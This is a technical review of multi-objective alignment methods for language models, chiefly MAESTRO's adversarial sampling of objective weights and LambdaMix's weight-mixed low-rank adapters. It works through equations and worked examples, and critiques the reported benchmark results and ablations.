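Relative weights avoid impossible requests only because they do not specify how high any score should be. A training method that compares the weights with scores has to set those levels itself, and the user never sees that choice. In MOC, the levels depend partly on the number of objectives. Equal weights on two objectives set each target at 0.5. Adding a third objective lowers every target to about 0.33, a drop of another third of a standard deviation, although the user has not asked for worse answers.

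Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Aligner* that fixed targets also waste information, because training only penalises a response for missing its target, even though the response still represents some valid balance between the objectives. Their method therefore adjusts the weights to fit the responses as well as the responses to fit the weights. A small network proposes weights for each prompt, and it is trained partly to move them towards the softmax of the response's reward scores, which converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one.

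Like matching proportions, this calculation doesn't measure a response's overall quality. At the standard setting, reward scores of 2 and 1 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of −1 and −2, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. Xu and colleagues account for quality separately by training the language model only on the highest-scoring responses, so the weights need to describe just the balance between objectives.

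Another option is to specify separately what should change and what should stay the same. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does this for adjustments to a model's internal activations, without fine-tuning. One term measures the distance from an absolute target, and a second, weighted by a coefficient, measures unwanted change elsewhere. The developer can instead put fixed limits on both errors, but the two versions generally have different solutions. He and colleagues likewise describe MOC's penalty as a relaxation of their original constraint, not an equivalent.

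For objectives where more is better, a simple change would be to penalise only scores below the target. With targets of 0.8 and 0.2, the strong response in the first table would then have no penalty, while the weak one would keep its error of 0.085. A policy that exceeded its targets at every setting could give the same answer whatever the weights, without penalty. That would be right for a question about baking bread, but it would remove some of the pressure that makes MOC's answers differ.

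## Choosing which weights to train on

MOC changes what training rewards at each setting of the objective weights. A developer can also change how often each setting comes up. Training usually aims for a high weighted score averaged over the settings drawn, so a policy can neglect settings that rarely come up. In the MO-ODPO experiments, a poor choice of α led to collapse, and the best value differed between benchmarks.

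Lee and colleagues found the same sensitivity with reinforcement learning. They compared training weights drawn mostly from the centre of the range (α = 5) with weights drawn mostly from the edges (α = 0.5). For two objectives, these values spread the draws very differently:

| α | Both weights between 0.25 and 0.75 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.2% |

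Sampling weights near the centre collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness, but not the one for harmlessness and helpfulness. The humour and helpfulness front was restored by sampling near the edges. Lee and colleagues add that the hard weights may change as the policy improves, in which case no fixed distribution would suit a whole training run.

The MAESTRO method adjusts the distribution of objective weights during training. Similar ideas exist outside language models. *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024) uses an evolutionary procedure instead of uniform draws to make training converge faster. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024) selects the best weight vectors from one epoch and uses them to update the distribution for the next. MAESTRO instead shifts its distribution towards the weights with the worst results.

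### The adversary

Write J_w(π) for the average weighted score of policy π when its prompts contain the weights w. MAESTRO's aim is

max over policies, min over α, of [ average of J_w(π) for w drawn from Dirichlet(α) ]

Here α has a separate parameter for each objective, so the distribution can lean towards one objective as well as towards the centre or the edges. An adversarial update rule changes α to lower the average score, while training changes the policy to raise it.

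If the adversary picked only the single worst setting of the weights, the policy would train at that setting alone, and the setting could jump suddenly as the policy changed. A Dirichlet distribution always covers some of the surrounding weights as well. Lee and colleagues limit each of the distribution's parameters to between 0.001 and 100, and prove that this keeps the adversary reasonably close to the worst case. For two objectives, if the score changes by at most L per unit of total change in the weights, the harshest permitted distribution gives an average score within about 0.14L of the lowest score.

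One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw weights from the current distribution for eight prompts and write them in front of the requests, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a description of each objective.
2. Sample one response to each prompt and score it with the reward models.
3. Turn each score r into a relative score, which is the average of σ(r − r′) over the scores r′ of the other seven responses on the same objective.
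4. Combine each response's relative scores into one number, R, using its weights.
5. Update α, so that weights with a low R become more common.
6. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts, sample and score responses, and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted rewards.

The update in step 5 is

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η × gᵢ)

gᵢ = average of (R − R̄) × [log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + α_m)]

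R̄ is the mean of R over the eight responses, η is a step size (0.1 for two objectives), and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The term in square brackets is positive when raising αᵢ would make the weights w more likely. If it is positive and those weights had an above-average R, the update lowers αᵢ, which makes them less likely.

Training starts with both parameters at 1, where the bracket simplifies to 1 + log wᵢ. Suppose a batch has three responses instead of eight, with these invented scores:

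| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Scores | Relative scores | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 4, 0 | 0.86, 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 4 | 0.03, 0.86 | 0.77 |

The mean of R is 0.72, so the three responses differ from it by about 0.054, −0.109 and 0.054. The brackets for helpfulness are 0.89, 0.31 and −1.30. Multiplying each difference by its bracket and averaging gives g₁ ≈ −0.019, and by symmetry g₂ is the same. Both parameters rise from 1 to about 1.0019, which makes balanced weights slightly more common.

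A single step is tiny, but one epoch on BeaverTails, with 30,000 prompts in batches of 64, allows about 470 of them. If all were this size, both parameters would end near 2.4. Real updates are noisier because the eight responses are to different prompts. If the balanced weights happen to be paired with difficult prompts, the adversary moves towards the centre even if the policy handles those weights well.

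### The main results

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data), BeaverTails and TL;DR (Reddit posts). The dialogue objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The humour reward comes from a classifier and is higher for brief, casual replies, so it conflicts with the helpfulness reward, which increases with detail.

The main experiments compared MAESTRO with Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and eleven PPO specialists, one for each setting tested. They did not include MO-ODPO. Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of MO-ODPO collapsed, so the experiments don't establish whether MAESTRO would beat a working version.

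The hypervolumes below are averages over five random seeds. The costs are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, on an A100 GPU:

| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humour, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | At least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
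| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |

The two dialogue results, both on BeaverTails, are clear because the gaps are several times the standard deviations. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups are practically tied. MAESTRO also stayed ahead of the other methods on harmlessness and helpfulness when reward models not used in training scored the same responses.

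The eleven specialists took 101.94 GPU-hours to train, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO used about as much compute as one specialist. The saving comes from training one model for one epoch. The adversary adds eight responses to every 64, so the same policy with a fixed distribution would use slightly less compute. The comparison gives no hypervolume for the specialists, but Lee and colleagues judge from the plotted fronts that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them.

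MAESTRO was also trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together and tested at 13 settings. It covered a wider region than the two souping methods and Rewards-in-Context, but this result is reported only as a plot, without a hypervolume. So it is hard to judge how well the adversary works with more objectives, which is when a developer most needs help choosing a distribution.

The worst-served setting gives a more direct test of what the adversary is for. Lee and colleagues report the lowest weighted score over the eleven settings, and the gap between the lowest and the highest. Adding the two gives the highest score:

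| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness: lowest | Highest | Humour, helpfulness: lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 2.19 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 2.19 | −0.05 | 2.26 |

On both pairs, MAESTRO's lowest score is much higher than any other method's, but its highest score is below those of both souping methods and Rewards-in-Context. Its average over the settings is still the best, at 1.32 against 1.12 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness. The worst-served users therefore do much better under MAESTRO than under the other methods, while the best-served do somewhat worse. The best-served are probably users who want only one objective, for whom souping provides a near-specialist model.

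On summaries, MAESTRO's lowest score ranked only fourth among the five methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the weak conflict between the two objectives, which leaves the adversary little to exploit.

### The adversary against fixed distributions

The baselines all differ from MAESTRO in how they receive the weights, in the training algorithm, or in both, so comparing them with MAESTRO doesn't isolate the effect of its adversary. The wording of the prompt also matters, since removing the descriptions of the objectives narrowed MAESTRO's front at the extremes. The evidence for the adversary therefore comes mainly from an ablation on HH-RLHF, in which Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with α fixed at 0.5, 1 or 5 for both objectives.

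No fixed value of α worked well on both pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 was the best of the three values, and MAESTRO's front was about as wide but had a better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst, and MAESTRO's front was substantially better than all three.

This supports the claim that the adversary can save a developer from searching for α. It is weaker evidence that the distribution has to keep changing as the policy learns, because all three fixed distributions treat the two objectives equally, whereas the adversary's can favour one, for example with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3. A fixed distribution that favours one objective might have done as well. One could test this by recording α during a MAESTRO run, then training a new policy with α fixed at its final value. If the new front were as good, the adversary would be useful for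 finding a suitable distribution, but the distribution would not need to change as the policy learns.

The ablation results are plots, without hypervolumes, so it is also hard to say how large the gains are.

A single Dirichlet distribution can also concentrate on the wrong weights because its shape is limited. With two objectives, it can favour one region or both ends, but it cannot favour weights near 0.3 and 0.7 while avoiding 0.5. If those were the hard weights, the adversary would have to cover the whole middle. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* uses a mixture of several Dirichlet distributions, which can have several peaks and would avoid this problem.

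### What a low score can mean

The adversary treats low-scoring weights as needing more training, but a score can also be low because no policy could do better at those weights.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), which MAESTRO builds on, proves a result that makes this likely. The best attainable weighted score is a convex function of w, because each fixed policy's score is a straight line in w and the best score at each w is the highest of these lines. Between any two settings, the best score never rises above the straight line joining their scores, and it usually falls below it. Where objectives conflict, even a perfect conditioned policy will therefore tend to score lowest at balanced weights.

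In the worked example, each response was the best of the three for its weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the helpful response has a weighted score of 3.6 and the balanced one scores 3. With equal weights, the balanced response scores 3 and the two extreme responses score 2 each. If these are the only responses available, the policy cannot improve at those weights, yet the adversary still moved towards equal weights.

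Lee and colleagues found much higher scores at the two ends of the weight range than near the centre. They conclude that the adversary concentrates on balanced weights, where the objectives conflict, rather than on a single objective. That answers one worry about worst-case training, but a perfect policy would show the same pattern of scores, so the pattern is not evidence that the balanced weights were under-trained.

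If low scores in the middle pull the adversary towards the centre, MAESTRO should drift towards the α = 5 distribution, which collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. Yet MAESTRO produced the best front. Perhaps α never rises that far in one epoch, or the policy learns to steer early, while the weights are still widely spread. A plot of α during training would help to explain this result.

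Relative scores correct for differences in level between objectives. If humour never scores above 1 while helpfulness reaches 4, humour-heavy weights would look neglected on raw scores even under a perfect policy. Relative scores avoid this because they average exactly 0.5 on every objective within a batch. They do not remove the sag, as the example shows, because a balanced response ranks in the middle on both objectives, while an extreme one ranks at the top on the more heavily weighted objective.

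The fronts on BeaverTails also hardly changed when Lee and colleagues normalised each reward by its minimum and maximum instead of using relative scores. The main advantage of relative scores is that the developer does not need to know those limits in advance.

### Why a constant model can look good

A second objection is that a policy can have an excellent worst case while ignoring its weights. Park and colleagues use max-min training for fairness between objectives, to find a single policy whose lowest score on any objective is as high as possible. They prove that this lowest score equals the minimum, across all choices of weights, of the best attainable weighted score. If a policy ignores its weights, its weighted score is lowest when all the weight is on its worst objective. So if policies may randomise, no policy conditioned on the weights can have a better worst-case score than the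 best policy that ignores them.

One of their examples has three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A constant policy that chooses between the first two by coin flip averages 1.5 on each objective, so its weighted score is 1.5 whatever the weights. A policy that always takes the best action for the weights scores 3 when all the weight is on one objective and 1.5 when the weights are equal. Both policies have a worst-case score of 1.5, but the second averages 2.25 over uniformly drawn weights.

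Taken literally, then, MAESTRO's objective gives a policy almost no reason to steer rather than use one well-chosen compromise. The Dirichlet distributions change little, because the adversary can concentrate tightly around the worst setting. MAESTRO's policies do steer, probably because training never reaches that extreme. The distribution starts uniform and moves slowly, and the policy gains by improving its score for the weights drawn each time.

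With relative scores, a policy that gives the same kind of answer at every weight averages about 0.5 on each objective regardless of the weights, so R differs between settings only by chance. The adversary then doesn't consistently favour any weights. It doesn't make the collapse worse, but it also doesn't send more training to the edges, where the policy most needs to change.

The theory behind MAESTRO does not rule out this outcome. Lee and colleagues assume that a single conditioned policy can come within some ε of the best attainable score at every weight, and prove that such a policy is also within ε of the best possible max-min value. They acknowledge that the converse fails, so a policy can be optimal for the worst case and still do poorly at particular weights. If ε is zero, the ideal policy is also optimal under any fixed distribution. The adversary could then help training reach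 that policy sooner, but training on a fixed distribution would have the same target.

The proof that an average can neglect hard weights also requires that the neglected weights initially score no higher than the others. Edge weights can violate this assumption. For example, a policy may score 3.2 at an edge where 4 is attainable, and 3 in the middle where 3 is the maximum. The adversary would then send more training to the middle because the score there is lower, even though only the edge score can improve.

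### Measuring the shortfall

The alternative is to extend the earlier comparison with specialists to every setting, using each specialist's score to approximate the best attainable:

shortfall at w = specialist's weighted score at w − conditioned policy's weighted score at w

With the three responses from the worked example, (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), the scores are:

| Weight on helpfulness | Best attainable | One style, always (3, 3) | Only the two extremes |
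|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest shortfall | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest score identifies the policy with only two extremes, but it is the same for the policy with one style as for perfect steering. The shortfall identifies both flawed policies. An adversary that followed the shortfall would train the first policy more on middle weights and the second more on extreme weights. With a perfect policy, it would have no reason to change the weights.

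Lee and colleagues measure the gap between the best- and worst-served weights and count a smaller gap as better. This measure is even less suitable on its own, because the gap is 1 for perfect steering and 0 for the policy with one style. They recognise this and advise reading the gap together with the lowest score and the front, but in this example only the front would reveal that the policy has collapsed to one style.

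Training specialists takes a lot of compute, but convexity reduces the number needed. Suppose a developer trains specialists at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and they reach the best attainable scores of 4, 3 and 4. At a weight of 0.75, the best attainable score is at most 3.5, halfway between the last two, and at least 3, because the balanced specialist scores 3 there. Three specialists would still take about 28 GPU-hours to train, roughly three times as much as MAESTRO, and real specialists fall short of the optimum. A conditioned policy may beat a poorly trained specialist, which would make the policy's measured shortfall negative.

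Lee and colleagues had already trained specialists at all eleven settings. They suggest testing their assumption about ε with the largest gap between MAESTRO and these specialists, and cite the matching fronts as support. But two fronts can match even if the policies reach the same point at different weights. Calculating the gap at each setting would show whether MAESTRO gives users what they asked for, and would require no further training.

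## Varying adapters and rewards together

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, uses the objective weights both to mix the parameters of the model that writes the responses and to combine the rewards that train it. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights affected LambdaMix far more than it affected a model that received them in the prompt. LambdaMix trains with online reinforcement learning, not DPO, so its results bear only indirectly on MO-ODPO.

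### One low-rank adapter per objective

A low-rank adapter is a small trainable correction to a large matrix of parameters. The developer freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product has the same shape as the original. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which Karouzos and Aletras use, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, for a total of 65,536 entries.

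LambdaMix has one adapter for each objective. With two objectives, the matrix in each adapted layer is

W = W₀ + c × (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, w₁ and w₂ are the objective weights, and c is a constant. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model applies 80 per cent of the first correction and 20 per cent of the second. Every B starts at zero, so the untrained model is the same at every setting and any steering has to come from training.

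Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) proposed this design in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* for networks that learn several tasks at once. They multiply each task's loss and its adapter by the same weight, which pushes each adapter to specialise in its own task. They also train the main network, whereas LambdaMix leaves it frozen.

### Scoring responses against each other

PPO, which MOC and MAESTRO use, normally trains a second network to predict how well the policy should do. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, does without that network. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of each response is

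(its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. As in PPO, clipping limits how much one update can change a response's probability.

A developer with several rewards could add up the weighted scores and then standardise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, each of two rewards is either 0 or 1, and the worse response earns neither. The better response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. If training standardises each reward before adding them, the better response gets an advantage of 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

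LambdaMix also standardises each reward first. For each response, it computes

zₖ = (Rₖ − group mean of Rₖ) / group standard deviation of Rₖ

U = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

advantage = (U − batch mean of U) / batch standard deviation of U

Here Rₖ is the score on objective k. Each batch has eight groups of eight responses, all generated with the same w₁ and w₂. These weights also set the adapter mixture, so each mixture is trained on the balance of objectives it is meant for.

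The standardisation can change which response wins. Take four responses with invented scores:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | z for helpfulness | z for harmlessness | U at w₁ = 0.5 | U at w₁ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | −1.16 | 1.16 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 5.2 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.16 | −1.16 | 0 | 0.70 |

With raw scores, the most helpful response would win at any helpfulness weight above about 0.05. After standardisation, the winner changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.5, as most users would expect. But a difference of 0.3 in harmlessness now counts as much as a difference of 6 in helpfulness, even if the 0.3 is only reward model error.

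### Which weights LambdaMix trains on

Training cycles through only four settings: all the weight on helpfulness, all on harmlessness, equal weights, and one random draw. An annealing rule starts all four at equal weights and gradually moves them apart. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a similar schedule so that the network learns general features first and specialises later. They argue that random draws can give one task too little weight for several steps or change the network abruptly.

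The weights move quickly toward the extremes. By the formula, the helpfulness-only setting reaches a weight of 0.77 after ten of the 500 updates and more than 0.99 after 40. Half of all updates therefore use weights at or near the extremes, where one adapter receives nearly all the weight and training. Another quarter use equal weights. The smooth changes at the eleven test settings are thus mostly interpolation between a few trained mixtures. This is good evidence that the adapters combine well, and it means LambdaMix did not need a carefully tuned distribution of weights.

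### Three tasks and four models

Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on these tasks:

- Answering requests helpfully and harmlessly, with scores from the Beaver reward and cost models of the Safe RLHF project.
- Solving GSM8K maths problems while following two instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.
- Rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording.

The last task used only the two largest models. The table gives hypervolumes, with the strongest baseline in each case:

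| Task | Model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix, rewards not standardised separately | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7030 | 0.7844 (HoE) |
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7678 | 0.7645 (merged specialists) |
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.8481 | 0.7760 (weights in prompt) |
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.8271 | 0.7962 (weights in prompt) |
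| Maths, instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.5581 (HoE) |
| Maths, instructions | Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 | 0.5986 (merged specialists) |
| Maths, instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 | 0.6947 (specialists) |
| Maths, instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 | 0.8299 (specialists) |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4378 | 0.4293 (HoE) |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.4552 | 0.4407 (specialists) |

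LambdaMix did best in seven of the ten cases, and its scores also followed the objective weights consistently. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on accuracy from 0 to 1 raised accuracy from 0.470 to 0.953 and lowered compliance from 0.978 to 0.745, with no reversals. Part of that trade-off comes from formatting, because an answer counts as accurate only if it is inside a particular pair of tags, and one of the possible instructions asks for the whole response as a single JSON object. A model that follows this instruction can drop the tags and have a correct answer marked as inaccurate.

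LambdaMix's advantage was smallest on the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, where mean harmlessness varied by only 0.319 and moved in the wrong direction at three of the ten steps. The prompted baseline did much better on the largest model, with a harmlessness span of 1.205, compared with 0.379 on Qwen3.5-9B. LambdaMix still had wider spans on the largest model (1.108 for helpfulness and 1.684 for harmlessness), but larger or newer models may follow weights in a prompt much better.

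LambdaMix was also inexpensive to train. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are:

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Weights in prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

These counts leave out training time.

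### Where LambdaMix lost

HoE, a hierarchical mixture of experts, beat LambdaMix on both tasks with Olmo 3 7B. It also had wider spans for helpfulness and harmlessness, 6.11 and 6.64 compared with 3.74 and 4.94. Karouzos and Aletras claim in the abstract that LambdaMix has a higher hypervolume than all conditioned and merging baselines on the first two tasks, which is accurate only because they put HoE in a separate category.

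Li, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced HoE in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*. It extracts adapters from existing specialists, merges some of them to cover intermediate objective weights, and trains small routers to choose between adapters based on the input. Karouzos and Aletras built a reduced version with two specialists and one merged adapter, which still trained on three times as many responses as LambdaMix. The extra responses may have mattered more on Olmo, because the untrained Olmo model scored much lower than the Qwen models.

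Another result on Olmo is hard to explain. One baseline gradually mixes the two specialists trained at the extremes, so its end points should be those specialists. Its mean helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 from one end to the other, but the five specialists listed in the same table, which should include those two, differed by only 0.53. Perhaps the merged adapters came from different training runs than the listed specialists. If so, results vary a great deal between runs, and Karouzos and Aletras report no measure of that variation.

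Standardising each reward separately helped in six of the ten cases and hurt in four. It helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two reward models had no common scale. In the maths task, both scores already ran from 0 to 1, and Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising such scores gives too much influence to whichever varies least within a group. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary GRPO, which gives too much credit to nearly indistinguishable responses when a group has little variation.

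*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the division by the standard deviation reduces the influence of hard questions that the model rarely gets right, which may be the ones it can learn most from. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO on a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format.

Standardisation also does not guarantee that weights have much effect, even when each weighting has its own model. Liu and colleagues trained separate seven-billion-parameter models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On problems from the AIME competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, whether or not the rewards were standardised separately. Only lowering the weight to 0.25 clearly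 increased that share. The length limit was so much easier to learn than correctness that the models met it almost regardless of its weight. The weights had a more predictable effect when they rewarded short answers only if the answers were also correct.

### How fair is the comparison?

The hypervolumes and spans for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B raise a doubt about the baselines:

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
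|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 |
| Weights in prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| HoE | 0.7602 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 |
| Five specialists (GDPO) | 0.7409 | 0.450 | 0.633 | 1, 1 |
| MOC | 0.7102 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6, 4 |
| PRISM | 0.6958 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 7, 5 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5, 5 |
| Untrained model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 | – |

PRISM and Panacea scored almost the same as the untrained model, and MOC scored only slightly higher. On Olmo and Qwen3-4B, MOC and PRISM scored below the untrained model. Training that barely improves a model is unlikely to have taught it to follow objective weights, so these results are weak evidence of how well the three methods can steer.

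PRISM did much better in its developers' own tests. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give each reward its own trainable prefix, add a shared prefix for bad responses, and combine the predictions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PRISM raised the share of correctly formatted answers to science questions from 0 to 95.3 per cent, and they report that users can adjust the balance between rewards at inference. They used other models and tasks, but PRISM clearly can change a model's behaviour.

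The shared training settings may have suited LambdaMix better than Panacea. All methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 500 updates, which lets each trainable parameter change by about 0.0005 at most. In Panacea, two matrices start with entries about a tenth as large as those in LambdaMix's matrix A, and the singular values between them start at zero. The product of such small numbers changes the model very little, so Panacea probably needed a higher learning rate or a longer run.

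The prompted baseline was also at a disadvantage. Its prompt labelled the objectives with names such as "ifeval_constraint" and "synthpai_utility" but did not explain them, although Lee and colleagues found that describing the objectives widened MAESTRO's front. For the rewriting task, every prompt asked for a "balanced operating point", even when one objective had all the weight.

LambdaMix covered more than twice the specialists' range on both objectives, and at equal weights it scored higher than all ten specialists on both. This is surprising because the specialist trained only for helpfulness used all 500 updates for that goal, while LambdaMix used only about a quarter of its updates for it. Probably either the specialists were undertrained or two adapters learned faster than one.

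### What the ablation isolates

The ablation avoids these problems because every version has the same two adapters, initialisation, data and training budget. Karouzos and Aletras fixed the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both at 0.5 and 0.5 during training, then tested every version at all eleven mixtures. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| Adapter mixture in training | Reward weights in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
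|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Varied | Fixed | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Fixed | Varied | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights steered the model hardly more than varying neither. In the maths task, the accuracy span was 0.287 for LambdaMix (which varies both), 0.050 when only the mixture varied, and 0.017 when only the reward weights did. The other tasks followed the same pattern.

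The formula for W shows why. If the reward weights stay equal, every mixture is trained towards the same balance of objectives, so training does not reward differences between the adapters. If the mixture stays equal, each adapter always contributes half of the correction. Updates that favour helpfulness and updates that favour harmlessness then train both adapters, so neither can specialise in one objective. When the mixture and reward weights vary together, updates that favour helpfulness mainly train the first adapter, and updates that favour harmlessness mainly train the second.

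The ablation shows that the steering comes from training each mixture on matching rewards, not from having two adapters or from seeing varied rewards. This is strong causal evidence for one design, although the result is unsurprising given the formula. The ablation doesn't show how closely the mixture weights must match the reward weights, which Karouzos and Aletras leave for future work. One could test this by drawing the two sets of weights independently.

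The ablation also doesn't establish that adapters are better than prompts, because the prompted baseline had one adapter and LambdaMix had two. Establishing that would require a prompted model with as many trainable parameters as LambdaMix and the same initialisation.

The hypervolumes have a different cause. The version with everything fixed reached 0.8203, above both partial versions and every baseline on that model. The objective weights never changed during its training, so its score came from good answers at a single balance of objectives. It beat the prompted baseline by 0.0443, nearly half of LambdaMix's lead of 0.0975.

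The GDPO specialist trained at equal weights had the same rewards and number of responses as the fixed version, but one adapter instead of two. It scored 5.040 on helpfulness and 7.747 on harmlessness, which gives a hypervolume of about 0.73. The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 therefore comes from the two-adapter set-up, not from changing the weights. The differences among the three controls are smaller and could be due to chance.

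### One prompt and the average

LambdaMix's averages on Qwen3.5-9B nearly always moved in the requested direction, but its harmlessness scores on the earlier marketing question, which asks for popular manipulation techniques, did not. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declines and offers ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explains how notices such as "Only 2 left!" create a fear of missing out, and warns against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it describes showing a high "original price" beside a discount.

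| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

At equal weights, the model's answer gets a lower weighted score than either extreme answer, and the most helpful answer dominates it. The reward models may have scored these answers wrongly, since a warning about fake timers hardly seems more harmful than advice on inflated prices.

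### What may carry over to DPO

The adapters do not require GRPO. A developer could mix them by the objective weights, sample two responses, label the pair using the same weights, as MO-ODPO does, and apply the DPO loss. The ablation suggests that the mixture and the labels would have to vary together. Karouzos and Aletras did not test this version.

Other studies give some reason to expect it to work. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO and with GRPO. The resulting models differed by less than a percentage point on Math500. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the online DPO model won 83.1 per cent of comparisons and the GRPO model 75.2 per cent, according to one judge. On Arena-Hard, another test, each model scored higher under a different judge. *Agentic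 Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and no clipping, a version of GRPO updates the model in a weighted sum of the directions that DPO uses for pairs. Neither study involves adjustable weights, so neither shows that the steering would still work after the change.

A DPO version would need a different standardisation. With only two responses, the current one gives the better response 0.71 and the worse one −0.71 on each reward, however far apart their scores are. If the objectives disagree, the label always follows the one with the larger weight, so every weight-sensitive pair changes order at a weight of exactly 0.5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.9 would produce the same labels, and training would not teach the policy any behaviour between the two extremes. A DPO version could avoid this by standardising over a larger group and then pairing its best and worst responses. Lanchantin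 and colleagues paired the best and worst responses in a group for instruction following, though with a single reward.

### More objectives and less harmlessness

All of these experiments use two objectives. Each further objective adds an adapter, and four training settings would cover the larger range of weights much more thinly. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the only evidence is scores from reward models, and no human or independent judge compared the answers.

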